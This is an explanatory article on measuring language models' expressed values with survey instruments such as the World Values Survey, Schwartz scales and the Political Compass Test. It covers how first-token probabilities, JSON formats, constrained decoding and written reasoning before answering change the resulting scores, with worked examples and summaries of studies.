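# Effect of reasoning before answering on language models' questionnaire value scores

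## How a model's value score is produced

Researchers measure the values a language model expresses by giving it survey questions, mostly ones that social scientists wrote for people, and scoring its answers much as they would score a person's. A language model is a program that takes in a passage of text (the prompt) and produces words likely to follow it. They use this method to study, for example, whether a chatbot leans left or which country's opinions its answers resemble. An item is one question or statement together with its answer options. A value score is the number researchers get by numerically coding a model's answers to the items that measure one value or attitude.

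Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may change the score. To tell whether it does, one has to know how the score is produced, because the same model can get different scores on the same item depending on how the researcher collects the answer.

### The questionnaires

Studies in this area often use three instruments. The World Values Survey, which started in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies, asks national samples about topics including religion, family, work and democracy. The theory of basic values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, sorts what people find important into ten kinds of goal, which several questionnaires measure. The Political Compass Test is an online quiz that places a respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. According to its website, the quiz includes the social axis because a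 single left-right line works for economics but badly for social attitudes.

Schwartz's ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, so someone who cares a great deal about power tends to care less about universalism. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats a value as a broad goal that holds across situations, whereas an attitude usually concerns a particular action or object. By that standard, many items in the other two instruments measure attitudes, from which researchers infer values.

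### From an answer to a number

The shortest of Schwartz's own questionnaires has 21 items. Each briefly describes a person, for instance someone to whom it is important to be rich, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Because a low answer means high importance, GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the scale, recommends first inverting each answer, that is, subtracting it from 7. Suppose a model answers 1, 2 and 2 to the three universalism items and 5 to both power items. The inverted answers are 6, 5 and 5 for universalism, which average 5.33, and 2 and 2 for power, which average 2.

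Centring then subtracts the respondent's mean over all 21 items from each value score. If that mean is 4.2, universalism becomes +1.13 and power −2.20. This corrects for respondents who call nearly every portrait "like me", so the centred score reflects how important each value is relative to the others. The scores are coarse because nine of the ten values rest on two items each. For those values, changing one answer by one step moves the uncentred score by half a point.

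Agree-disagree questionnaires often mix statements for and against the same value, so the researcher must reverse the answers to the statements against it. For example, "old customs hold a society back" counts against tradition. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), an answer of 5 to that statement becomes 1, and in general *x* becomes 6 − *x*. Mixing the statements reduces the effect of a tendency to agree with everything. A respondent who strongly agrees with every statement would score 5 for tradition if all the statements favoured it, but 3 if half opposed it.

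Some researchers combine instruments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, took 242 items from the World Values Survey and converted the answers into Schwartz's ten dimensions:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{q=1}^{242} \mathbf{w}_q \odot \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi(a)$$

Here *P(a | q)* is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to item *q*, and *φ(a)* converts that answer into ten numbers, one for each value. Each item also has ten weights **w**, one for each value. A weight is +1 if agreement counts for the value, −1 if it counts against the value (reverse-coding), and 0 if it has no bearing on it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number by the weight for the same value.

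The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions with four options each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates. A model's profile is its set of value scores on all the dimensions of a questionnaire, so it has ten numbers for Schwartz's values and two for the Compass.

### Tokens, temperature and sampling

A model writes its answer one token (a word, piece of a word, digit or punctuation mark) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, a prompt might ask for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in response to this invented item measuring tradition: "A town should keep up its old festivals even when few people attend." The model might assign probability 0.08 to the digit 2, 0.20 to 3, 0.40 to 4 and 0.12 to 5, and the remaining 0.20 to words that open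 a sentence, such as "As" or "I". If the researcher counts only the digits and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, they become 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.15.

Decoding is the rule that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which here means 4 on every attempt. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so repeated attempts can differ. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the four probabilities become roughly 0.03, 0.18, 0.72 and 0.07. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

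The choice of decoding method affects the score. Over many samples, the same model's average answer to the festival item is 3.70 at temperature 1 and 3.83 at temperature 0.5, while the standard deviation falls from 0.84 to 0.58. Greedy decoding would always record a 4, even though the model has a one-in-four chance of answering 3. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

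A run is one complete administration of an item or questionnaire. Researchers can ask each item in a fresh conversation, ask the items in turn within one conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. The survey software presented in *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) supports all three arrangements. When items share a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so they can influence later ones.

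### Direct answering, chain-of-thought and thinking mode

In direct answering, the model gives its option without writing any reasoning first. Libovický's direct prompt on the importance of family includes the instruction "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else." Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its steps before it answers. Libovický's chain-of-thought version of the prompt asks for a step-by-step justification first and the number at the end.

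Each token a model generates depends only on the text before it, so reasoning can change the probability of a number only if it comes before that number. When a researcher asks for "a number and a short reason", the reason is a justification written after the answer and cannot have affected it.

Developers have also trained models to reason without any such instruction. A thinking mode is a provider setting that makes a reasoning-trained model produce reasoning tokens before its visible answer. Many providers also offer a reasoning effort setting, often with levels such as low, medium and high, that roughly controls how much reasoning the model writes. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer in one run, whether a prompt or a setting caused it.

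Researchers can easily mislabel an experiment as direct answering when thinking mode is on. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that reasoning models write their reasoning first under every answer format a researcher might impose. A prompt that demands only a label therefore doesn't test direct answering in this mode, even if the visible reply is a single digit.

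### One item, five ways of answering

The table shows the festival item answered in five ways. The outputs are invented, but *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that real models' answers to the Political Compass Test also change with the answer format.

| Way of answering | What the model produces | How it becomes a number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
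| First-token reading | Probabilities for the first token | Average of the options, weighted by probability | 3.7 |
| Label only | "4" | Software reads the digit | 4 |
| JSON | {"answer_option": 3} | Software reads the field | 3 |
| Reasoning, then label | Four sentences on costs and on who should decide, then "2" | Software reads the final digit | 2 |
| Free essay | Three paragraphs with points on both sides and a mild preference for keeping one festival | A reader or classifier assigns a position | 3 or 4 |

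First-token reading takes the score from the probabilities of the first output token. If 4 is the most probable option, a researcher who reports the top option gets 4, while one who reports the weighted average can get a different score from the same probabilities. Some of the probability may also fall on tokens that are not options, such as 0.20 on "As" and "I". Dropping that 0.20 assumes that the model would have spread those cases over the options in the same proportions, which nobody has checked at that point. Some options may also be missing from the data, because OpenAI's programming interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, as Ahnert and colleagues note. Researchers can avoid that by restricting the vocabulary to the options. They can also start the reply with a fixed phrase such as "My answer is" and read the probabilities after it.

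Some replies to a label-only prompt contain no label. A model may begin with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and never choose an option. Röttger and colleagues count such replies to the Political Compass Test as invalid. A researcher can leave these items out of the score or add firmer wording to the prompt, such as "You have to pick one of the four options". This choice affects which answers go into the average.

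JSON is a text format with named fields that software can read reliably. Researchers often pair it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format or fall outside the option list. The model then cannot open with "As an AI" and must choose an option, even if it would otherwise have declined. The digit also now follows a bracket and a field name, so its probabilities may differ from those of a bare reply. In the table, this difference changes a 4 to a 3.

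When a model reasons first, it writes several sentences before giving the digit. Ahnert and colleagues did this in JSON by placing a "reasoning" field before the answer field. In the invented run, the reasoning focused on costs and the answer was 2. Another sampled trace might have started with what the festivals mean to older residents and ended with a 4. Chance therefore affects both the reasoning and the choice of digit.

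The essay's open-ended stance is the position that a reader or classifier finds in it and assigns a number to. Coders can reasonably disagree about whether a mild preference is a 3 or a 4, or whether an essay that argues both sides has a position at all. Ahnert and colleagues had the same model classify its own text using a second prompt, and the wording of that prompt can also change the number.

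### Four separate questions

A claim that reasoning "changes a model's values" could mean that the average answer changes, that repeated answers vary more or less, that answers are further from neutral, or that the score agrees better or worse with other evidence of the model's stance. Item spread is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. Extremity is an answer's distance from the neutral point of its scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The invented answers below, four runs each, show that the mean, spread and extremity can change independently.

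| Direct answering | Reasoning before answering | Mean | Item spread | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |

If a model goes from steady disagreement to steady agreement, a study that measures only stability or extremity would miss the reversal. Averaging can also hide a change in extremity. If two items measure tradition and the coded answers go from 4 and 2 to 5 and 1, the value score stays at 3 although both answers have moved to the ends of the scale. Extremity therefore has to be measured on the separate items, before averaging.

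It also depends on the scale having a neutral point. The Political Compass Test offers no neutral option, so with the answers coded 1 to 4, the middle is 2.5 and every valid answer is at least half a step away from it. Schwartz's six-point scale has four options that express some likeness to the person in the portrait and two that express none. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the scale has more steps on the positive side because respondents in pretests used that side more. Its arithmetic middle, 3.5, falls between "somewhat like me" and "a little like me", so it does not represent a neutral opinion.

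Reasoning can move a model's score closer to one kind of evidence and further from another, so a claim about agreement needs to name the comparison. Suppose reasoning moves an answer from 4 to 5, the average in a national survey is 4.6, and readers code the model's essays on the subject as 4. The gap to the survey average shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, while the gap to the essays grows from 0 to 1. Reasoning has made the questionnaire more useful to a researcher who wants simulated survey respondents, but less useful for predicting what the model will write when a user asks about festivals.

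## Answers without written reasoning: single tokens, labels and JSON

Researchers can get an answer without written reasoning by reading token probabilities or by asking for a bare label or JSON. When these answers are compared with answers given after reasoning, any fault in the method can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

### Reading the first token

First-token reading needs no generated text. The researcher formats the item, its options and an instruction such as "answer with a number" as a chat message, up to the point where the model's reply begins. The model processes this prompt once. From the probabilities for the reply's first token, the researcher picks out those that belong to options, adds together variants of the same option (such as "4" with and without a space before it) and divides each result by their total:

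$$\hat{p}(o) = \frac{p(o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} p(o')}$$

Here *O* is the set of options and *p(o)* is the probability that the reply opens with option *o*. The denominator is the share of the first-token probability that falls on the options. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the option mass.

This method gives the whole distribution in one pass through the model, while sampling needs many replies to estimate it. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* to simulate World Values Survey answers for 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. They requested the 20 most probable first tokens, kept the option letters and rescaled their probabilities.

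Some models produce "10" as two tokens, "1" and then "0". On the 1-to-10 scales common in the World Values Survey, the probability of the first token "1" therefore combines the answers 1 and 10. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes how to separate them by multiplying the probability of the first digit by that of the second digit given the first, and counting a single digit as an answer only if the reply ends there.

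### What rescaling hides

Suppose a different model gets the festival item and is about to open with a phrase instead of a number. These probabilities are invented.

| First token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "As" | 0.55 | dropped |
| "My" | 0.30 | dropped |
| "I" | 0.10 | dropped |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.03 | dropped |

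The option mass is 0.02, and the weighted average after rescaling is 3.75. That is almost the same as the 3.70 from the earlier festival example, where the option mass was 0.80, so the rescaled numbers don't show the difference in option mass.

Suppose that replies beginning with "As" continue "As an AI, I don't hold opinions", and that most replies beginning with "My" continue "My answer is 2". Out of 100 sampled replies, about 55 would decline, about 30 would begin with "My" and mostly give a 2, and only two would open with a digit. The score of 3.75 is based only on those two. It is also sensitive to small changes in probability. Moving one percentage point from "As" to the digit 2 would lower the score from 3.75 to 3.17, while adding the same point to the 2 in the earlier example would lower its score only from 3.70 to 3.68.

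Option mass can be far lower than this in real models. Guo and colleagues tested a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, the median option mass was about 10⁻¹⁵. The model began its reply with a letter answering the quoted question and gave its forecast afterwards. Rescaling still returned a forecast for every passage. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at ranking which questions a reader would answer correctly (0.493 on a measure where 0.5 is chance). When the researchers instead started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", a fixed opening that they call an answer stem, and read the next token, the figure rose to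 0.615.

That experiment used forecasts rather than value items, but a questionnaire that puts all its items in one prompt may have a similar risk, since each item can come with its own answer instruction.

A score can still be informative when the option mass is tiny. Guo and colleagues also examined a method that asks a model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False". Three Qwen3 models assigned those two words almost no probability (medians of at most 10⁻⁷), yet comparing the two after rescaling still separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance (0.66 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another). The researchers could check this only because the questions had right answers. Value items have none, so a researcher can't tell whether a score with a low option mass means anything.

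High option mass isn't enough either. In another scoring prompt, putting a space before each option raised the mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but only because all five options then began with the same space token, whose probability doesn't distinguish a 1 from a 5. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the options' first tokens differ and looking at what the model writes without restrictions.

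Some researchers now report the option mass with their results. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* treats a measurement as only partly observed if the valid answers hold less than 0.90 of the probability, and excludes it from analyses that need a full distribution. That rule would exclude both festival readings, including the one with a mass of 0.80.

### First tokens against written answers

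Two papers from 2024 compared models' first-token answers with the same models' written answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys to six models trained to follow instructions. For the first-token answer, they took the option whose token was most probable. For the written answer, they let the model reply in full and used a classifier, 99% accurate in their test, to identify the chosen option. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders.

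The answer read from the first token differed from the answer in the generated text in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but a considerable share was unrelated to them. The smallest Llama 2 refused 51.4% of the time, and first-token reading misses most refusals written as ordinary prose. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it.

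Including an example reply in the prompt could make first-token answers less reliable. When the template showed "Answer: C" as the format, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The researchers concluded that such examples are a poor fit for opinion questions, which have no correct option to show.

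*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared how robust first-token answers and written answers are to trivial changes in questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style knowledge questions. The mismatch between the two kinds of answer ranged from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Some of it arose because the Llama 2 models always opened with a space token and Gemma usually opened with "Answer:". Reading a later token made the first-token answers only slightly more robust.

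The researchers also shuffled the options and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always picks the same option and rises as its choices vary more. For Gemma, the entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones. For Mistral, which usually began its reply with the option's letter, both were 0.52. So first-token answers did about as well as written ones when the model began its reply with the label, and did worse the more often it began with something else.

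These models are old by now. The more recent evidence is mixed, and most of it depends on how firmly the prompt pushes the model to open with a label:

- Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, added a case in which the first token is a valid label but doesn't mean what it seems to, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A fixed answer stem raised the average accuracy of all eight models they tested, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points.
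- Jian and colleagues checked first-token distributions on World Values Survey questions against 100 sampled replies per prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.980. Their prompt included three worked examples ("What is 1+1?") with single-letter replies, and it gave the model a persona to answer as. Both probably raise the option mass, and when the mass is close to 1, rescaling changes almost nothing. The four models in this check date from 2024.
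- Ahnert and colleagues, who compared eight ways of collecting answers with human survey data, also varied the options, using full text or letters, in the original or reversed order. They measured how well a model's answers agreed across the four versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token reading scored 0.27 and a JSON answer with a restricted option list scored 0.74. Restricting the first token to the options brought first-token reading up to 0.53.

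Jian and colleagues show that first-token readings can match written answers when the prompt drills the model in the answer format. Ahnert and colleagues show that the readings are often unstable without such a prompt. None of these rechecks measures the mismatch between first-token readings and written answers on value items in the leading models of 2026.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on a single option, and that the same persona gave the same answer to the same question on more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark. A narrow first-token distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a firm position. The narrowness may be an effect of instruction tuning, since models matched human answers better before that training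 in every family the researchers could compare.

When the model's thinking mode is on, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. Those probabilities depend on the one reasoning trace the model happened to write.

### Labels, JSON requests and constrained decoding

A researcher who wants text instead of probabilities can prompt for a bare label, prompt for JSON, or prompt for JSON and enforce the format with constrained decoding.

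| Method | What the prompt asks for | Tokens the model can produce | What happens if it would have declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only instruction | A number and nothing else | Any | The reply has no label |
| JSON request | An object with an answer field | Any | The JSON is missing or broken, or the field holds a refusal |
| JSON with constrained decoding | An object with an answer field | Only those that fit the format and option list | An option appears anyway |

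Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how the software updates the list of permitted tokens before each new token. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write one step as follows, where *P* is the model's own probability for token *s* at step *t*, *V* is the set of permitted tokens and *Z* is their total probability:

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_t} P(s)$$

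If the only valid outputs are the digits 1 to 5, constrained decoding is equivalent to rescaling the first-token probabilities over those digits and drawing one at random. In the example with an option mass of 0.02, it would return a 4 in about 70 of 100 runs, and the data would not show the replies that would have declined or given a 2. A firmly worded prompt, like the ones Röttger and colleagues used to force a choice on the Political Compass Test, still leaves some refusals visible.

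Options that take several tokens add another distortion, because the software rescales the probabilities at each token without accounting for the tokens that follow. As an invented example, suppose the permitted options are "Strongly agree", "Agree", "Disagree" and "Strongly disagree". The model gives 0.30 to the token "Strong", mostly as the start of "Strong communities need shared customs", 0.10 to "Agree", and almost nothing to "Disagree". The mask permits "Strong" because "Strongly" begins with it, and rescaling raises the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. After "Strong", the model might give only 0.01 to "ly", but the mask forces it. Three quarters of the answers therefore begin with "Strongly", whereas without the mask the model would write "Agree" about 33 times as often as an answer beginning with "Strongly". An enforced format could thus make answers more extreme by itself. Single-character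 labels avoid this problem.

With JSON, the distortion happens earlier in the reply, where it is harder to notice. Once the reply contains a brace and the field name "answer_option", which works much like an answer stem, a digit is the natural next token, so the permitted tokens at that step probably hold nearly all of the probability. If the model would have declined, the mask already blocked the refusal at the opening brace. A researcher who inspects only the probabilities of the digit would see nothing wrong.

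### Why field order matters

A model writes a JSON object from left to right, so a "reasoning" field can influence the answer only if it comes before the answer field. Reasoning written after the answer is only a justification.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words. They used JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but doesn't fix the order of the fields. The model put the "answer" key before the "reason" key in every reply, so they were unintentionally testing direct answering instead of step-by-step reasoning. The model did much worse in JSON mode than when a prompt merely asked for JSON.

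The same mistake is easy to make with value items, and harder to notice because there is no accuracy score that would drop. Software that reads JSON generally ignores field order, so a table of parsed answers may not record which field came first. Researchers need to keep the raw replies or, as Ahnert and colleagues did, enforce a schema that fixes the order.

### A census of 44 models

Just asking for JSON can change what a model chooses. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, took 31 short prompts from *The One-Word Census* (2026), an earlier study of plain chat that has since grown to 105 models. Thirty of the prompts have the form "Name a tree", and the other is "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times. The JSON version added a clause asking for an object with one field, "word", but nothing enforced the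 format.

On "Pick a word", the models' most common answer was "serendipity" both in plain chat, with 41% of answers, and in JSON, with 64%. The number of different words fell from 52 in plain chat to 36 in JSON. The effect was smaller and uneven over the full set of prompts. Only six models individually showed a statistically significant change, all towards the common answers.

Parikh also tested 144 stable defaults, which are unusual answers that a model gives repeatedly in chat, such as always naming gouda when asked for a cheese. In 20 new samples of each in both chat and JSON, the JSON request significantly changed the answers for 76 of them (53%), compared with about 10% expected by chance. In 29% of cases, the model switched to the most common answer. The JSON request could also create a new default. Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" for a colour in chat but always did in JSON.

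Repeated answers from the same model were nearly as varied in JSON as in chat, with an average of 0.39 distinct answers per sample in JSON and 0.42 in chat. So the main change was in which answer a model favoured, which would shift the mean of a value score more than it would reduce item spread.

XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the full set, and square brackets around the answer made the models' choices slightly more diverse. Parikh suspects the main cause is training models to use software tools, which often exchange JSON and XML. That fits the pattern, but the study cannot separate the effect of this training from what the models learned about JSON from ordinary text. The study also used only one wording for each format, so part of the effect could come from the wording.

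None of the census prompts was a value item. Naming one word from thousands of equally good ones is unlike placing oneself on a five-point scale, and a habit of answering "cerulean" tells us little about how a model rates tradition. But the census does cast doubt on the assumption that a JSON request is a neutral way to collect an answer. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and in the three where it changed, the most common chat answer had a relatively small share ("ant", for an insect, had 43%). If value items behave similarly, the format would matter most on the items where a model's answers vary most.

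### Format limits and accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether restricting a model's output format makes it perform worse. Tam and colleagues reported that it does when the task needs reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed particular JSON fields. Only about 0.1% of its JSON replies were unreadable, so unreadable replies explain little of the drop. It scored 74.7% when asked for JSON without prescribed fields. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. The researchers guessed that restricting the possible answers prevented some selection errors.

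In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons of JSON and free-text answers had usually changed the prompt and output format as well as the mask. They kept the prompt and expected format fixed and switched the mask on and off, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models did at least as well with the mask on as with it off. The largest gain, 17.4%, came from masks that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by permitting exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. Geng and colleagues had already found gains of up to 4% from constrained decoding.

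Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed prompt and reasoning trace, constrained decoding cannot make a permitted answer less likely, because it divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1 at every step. If the correct answer is permitted, the model is therefore at least as likely to give it as it would be without the constraint.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tam and colleagues found losses from formatting instructions even without a mask, and traced one of their worst results to field order. Nguyen and colleagues find a gap between reasoning inside a JSON field and reasoning in free text, but they attribute it to the prompt and the format. Similarly, in Parikh's census, which used a task without right answers, enforcing the JSON format on the 36 models that supported it narrowed the answers only slightly more than asking for it had.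 The evidence now suggests that the text a model reads and writes around its answer matters more than the mask.

Accuracy results show that a format can change which option a model picks, sometimes on a quarter of the questions, and how often software can recover an answer. They don't show which way a value score would move. The proof doesn't apply to value items either, because it needs a correct answer among the permitted ones, and making a 4 more probable on the festival item is neither a gain nor a loss. A mask that deletes "As an AI, I don't hold opinions" or "it depends on the cost" does no harm on an exam question, where such a reply is a failure to answer, but on a value item the reply may be the position the model would have taken, so deleting it changes what the researcher set out to measure.

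The safest baseline for studying the effect of reasoning differs from the reasoning condition only in having no reasoning. The two JSON methods of Ahnert and colleagues come close to this. Both restrict the answer to the same option list, and the main difference is that one has a "reasoning" field before the answer. With thinking mode off, a difference in score between them is much easier to attribute to reasoning than a difference between a first-token reading and a free-text chain of thought, which also differ in readout and format.

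## How written reasoning changes the answer that follows

The text in a "reasoning" field differs from run to run, so a score taken after reasoning is an average over many possible texts. That average may differ from the score the model gets when it answers directly.

### Averaging over reasoning traces

The probability of an answer after reasoning is a sum over every trace the model could have written:

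$$P_{\text{reasoning}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Here *P(r | q)* is the probability that the model writes trace *r* in response to item *q*, and *P(a | q, r)* is the probability that it then gives answer *a*. There are too many possible traces to add up, so researchers sample some and average the results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this sum in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They point out that the sum differs from the probability of the same answer without thinking, which doesn't average over traces.

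A model's answer probabilities when it responds directly can differ from its probabilities after reasoning, even when the latter are averaged over all the traces it might write. Averaging over an intermediate step gives back the overall probability only when both describe the same process. In direct answering, the model computes the probabilities of the digits straight after the item, whereas with reasoning it computes them after the item and a trace. It doesn't produce its direct answer by going through possible traces, so the two distributions would match only if training had made them match.

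Training does not require a model's average answer after reasoning to match its answer without reasoning. Training on ordinary text rewards a model for predicting the next token in whatever context it is given, and training for reasoning rewards traces that end in a correct answer. For example, Zhou and colleagues' objective is the probability of reaching a correct answer after thinking, and it has no term for the answer the model would give without thinking. On an arithmetic problem, both ways of answering are at least drawn towards the same correct number, but a value item has no correct answer. Reasoning can therefore shift the average score, in a direction that depends on what the model tends to write about.

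When the model answered the festival item directly, its mean answer was 3.70, with half of the probability on 4 and a quarter on the neutral 3. It could instead reason first and write one of three kinds of trace. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the trace is mainly about | Probability of such a trace | Answers that follow | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost to the town | 0.40 | 2 (95%), 3 (5%) | 2.05 |
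| What the festival means to older residents | 0.40 | 4 (95%), 5 (5%) | 4.05 |
| Keeping traditions alive | 0.20 | 5 (95%), 4 (5%) | 4.95 |

The formula gives probabilities of 0.38 for the answer 2, 0.02 for 3, 0.39 for 4 and 0.21 for 5. The mean falls from 3.70 to 3.43, and the neutral answer, 3, almost disappears. If the model wrote about costs less often, the mean would rise instead.

### Certain within a run, varied across runs

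The same example shows how reasoning can make a model more certain in each run and less consistent across runs. The law of total variance splits the variance of the answer *A* into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid r)]}_{\text{within a trace}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[A \mid r])}_{\text{between traces}}$$

Within-trace variance is the variation that remains once the trace is fixed. In the example it is only about 0.05, because every trace puts 95% of the probability on one option. Between-trace variance measures how far apart the traces' mean answers (2.05, 4.05 and 4.95) are, and it is 1.38. The total variance is 1.43, which gives an item spread of 1.19. Direct answering has no trace, so all its variance counts as within-trace. That variance is 0.71, which gives an item spread of 0.84.

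After reasoning, the model gives its preferred option a probability of 95%, compared with 50% when it answers directly, yet its answers to the item vary more. If the model wrote about older residents every time, however, the between-trace variance would be zero and the item spread would drop to 0.22. The law of total variance allows both outcomes, so only repeated runs can show which one occurs for a given model and item.

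A researcher who reads the option probabilities after a single reasoning trace would see an item spread of 0.22 and could easily conclude that the model's view is firm. Reading the probabilities after many traces is better, but it saves little effort compared with recording the digits, because it removes only the within-trace variance, about 3% of the total. So once the model reasons, reading first-token probabilities no longer lets researchers avoid collecting a large sample.

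*ODAR* (2026), a paper on directing questions to suitable models, applies the same law to how improbable a model's output is. It assumes that on demanding reasoning tasks, switching between contradictory lines of reasoning adds more variance than differences in wording. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that certainty rises within a run. Researchers gave models that handle images and text 200 maths questions, then repeatedly asked them to reason further and answer again, with all the earlier text still in context. After one round, the models' probabilities for their own answers rose to nearly 1. This effect is stronger than in a single run because the text included the earlier answer. But the paper reports that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting creates a weaker form of the same pressure, even when the trace never states the answer word for word.

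An answer can also change several times before it settles. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop a trace partway, sample many continuations from the text written so far and count the final answers. At the start of a trace, this count estimates the model's answer probabilities across all possible traces, and by the end it has usually narrowed to one option. They tested sixteen open models on maths and science questions and recorded the point after which one answer kept at least 80% of the probability. That point varied about twice as much within a single model and benchmark as between models.

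### Swapping reasoning between models

If a trace largely fixes the answer that follows it, another model that reads the same trace should give the same answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open reasoning models on about 4,600 items from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each item. Most items ask whether a statement is true, undetermined or false given a short passage, and the rest ask which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The collection overrepresents items on which people disagree.

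Each model wrote its own traces. The researchers then gave every model's traces to all seven models and read the probabilities of the option letters at the first token after the trace. This produced a seven-by-seven table of results, with one row for each model reading the traces and one column for each model that wrote them. They filled in such a table for accuracy, for the distance between the model's probabilities and the spread of the 100 people's labels, and for how well the model's ranking of the options matched people's ranking. They then used analysis of variance to work out how much of the differences in each table came from the source of the trace and how much from the model reading it. These are the shares for one of the two sets with three options:

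| Measure | Source of the trace | Model reading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Distance from people's labels | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Ranking of the options | 13.1% | 71.1% |

The trace's share is so large for accuracy because accuracy depends only on the top option, and a trace usually ends by naming an option. A model that reads "so the statement is undetermined" will choose "undetermined", whichever model wrote it. Chen and colleagues also cut the traces into ten parts and had the models answer after each part. The trace's share was 4.3% halfway through, 38.3% after eight parts, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% at the end, so most of the effect came from the last few sentences.

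The 99% is a share of the differences between cells of the table, not the share of correct answers that reasoning produced. On this set, the models' accuracy after their own reasoning was only 60.9% to 68.9%, and five of the seven were less accurate than before reasoning.

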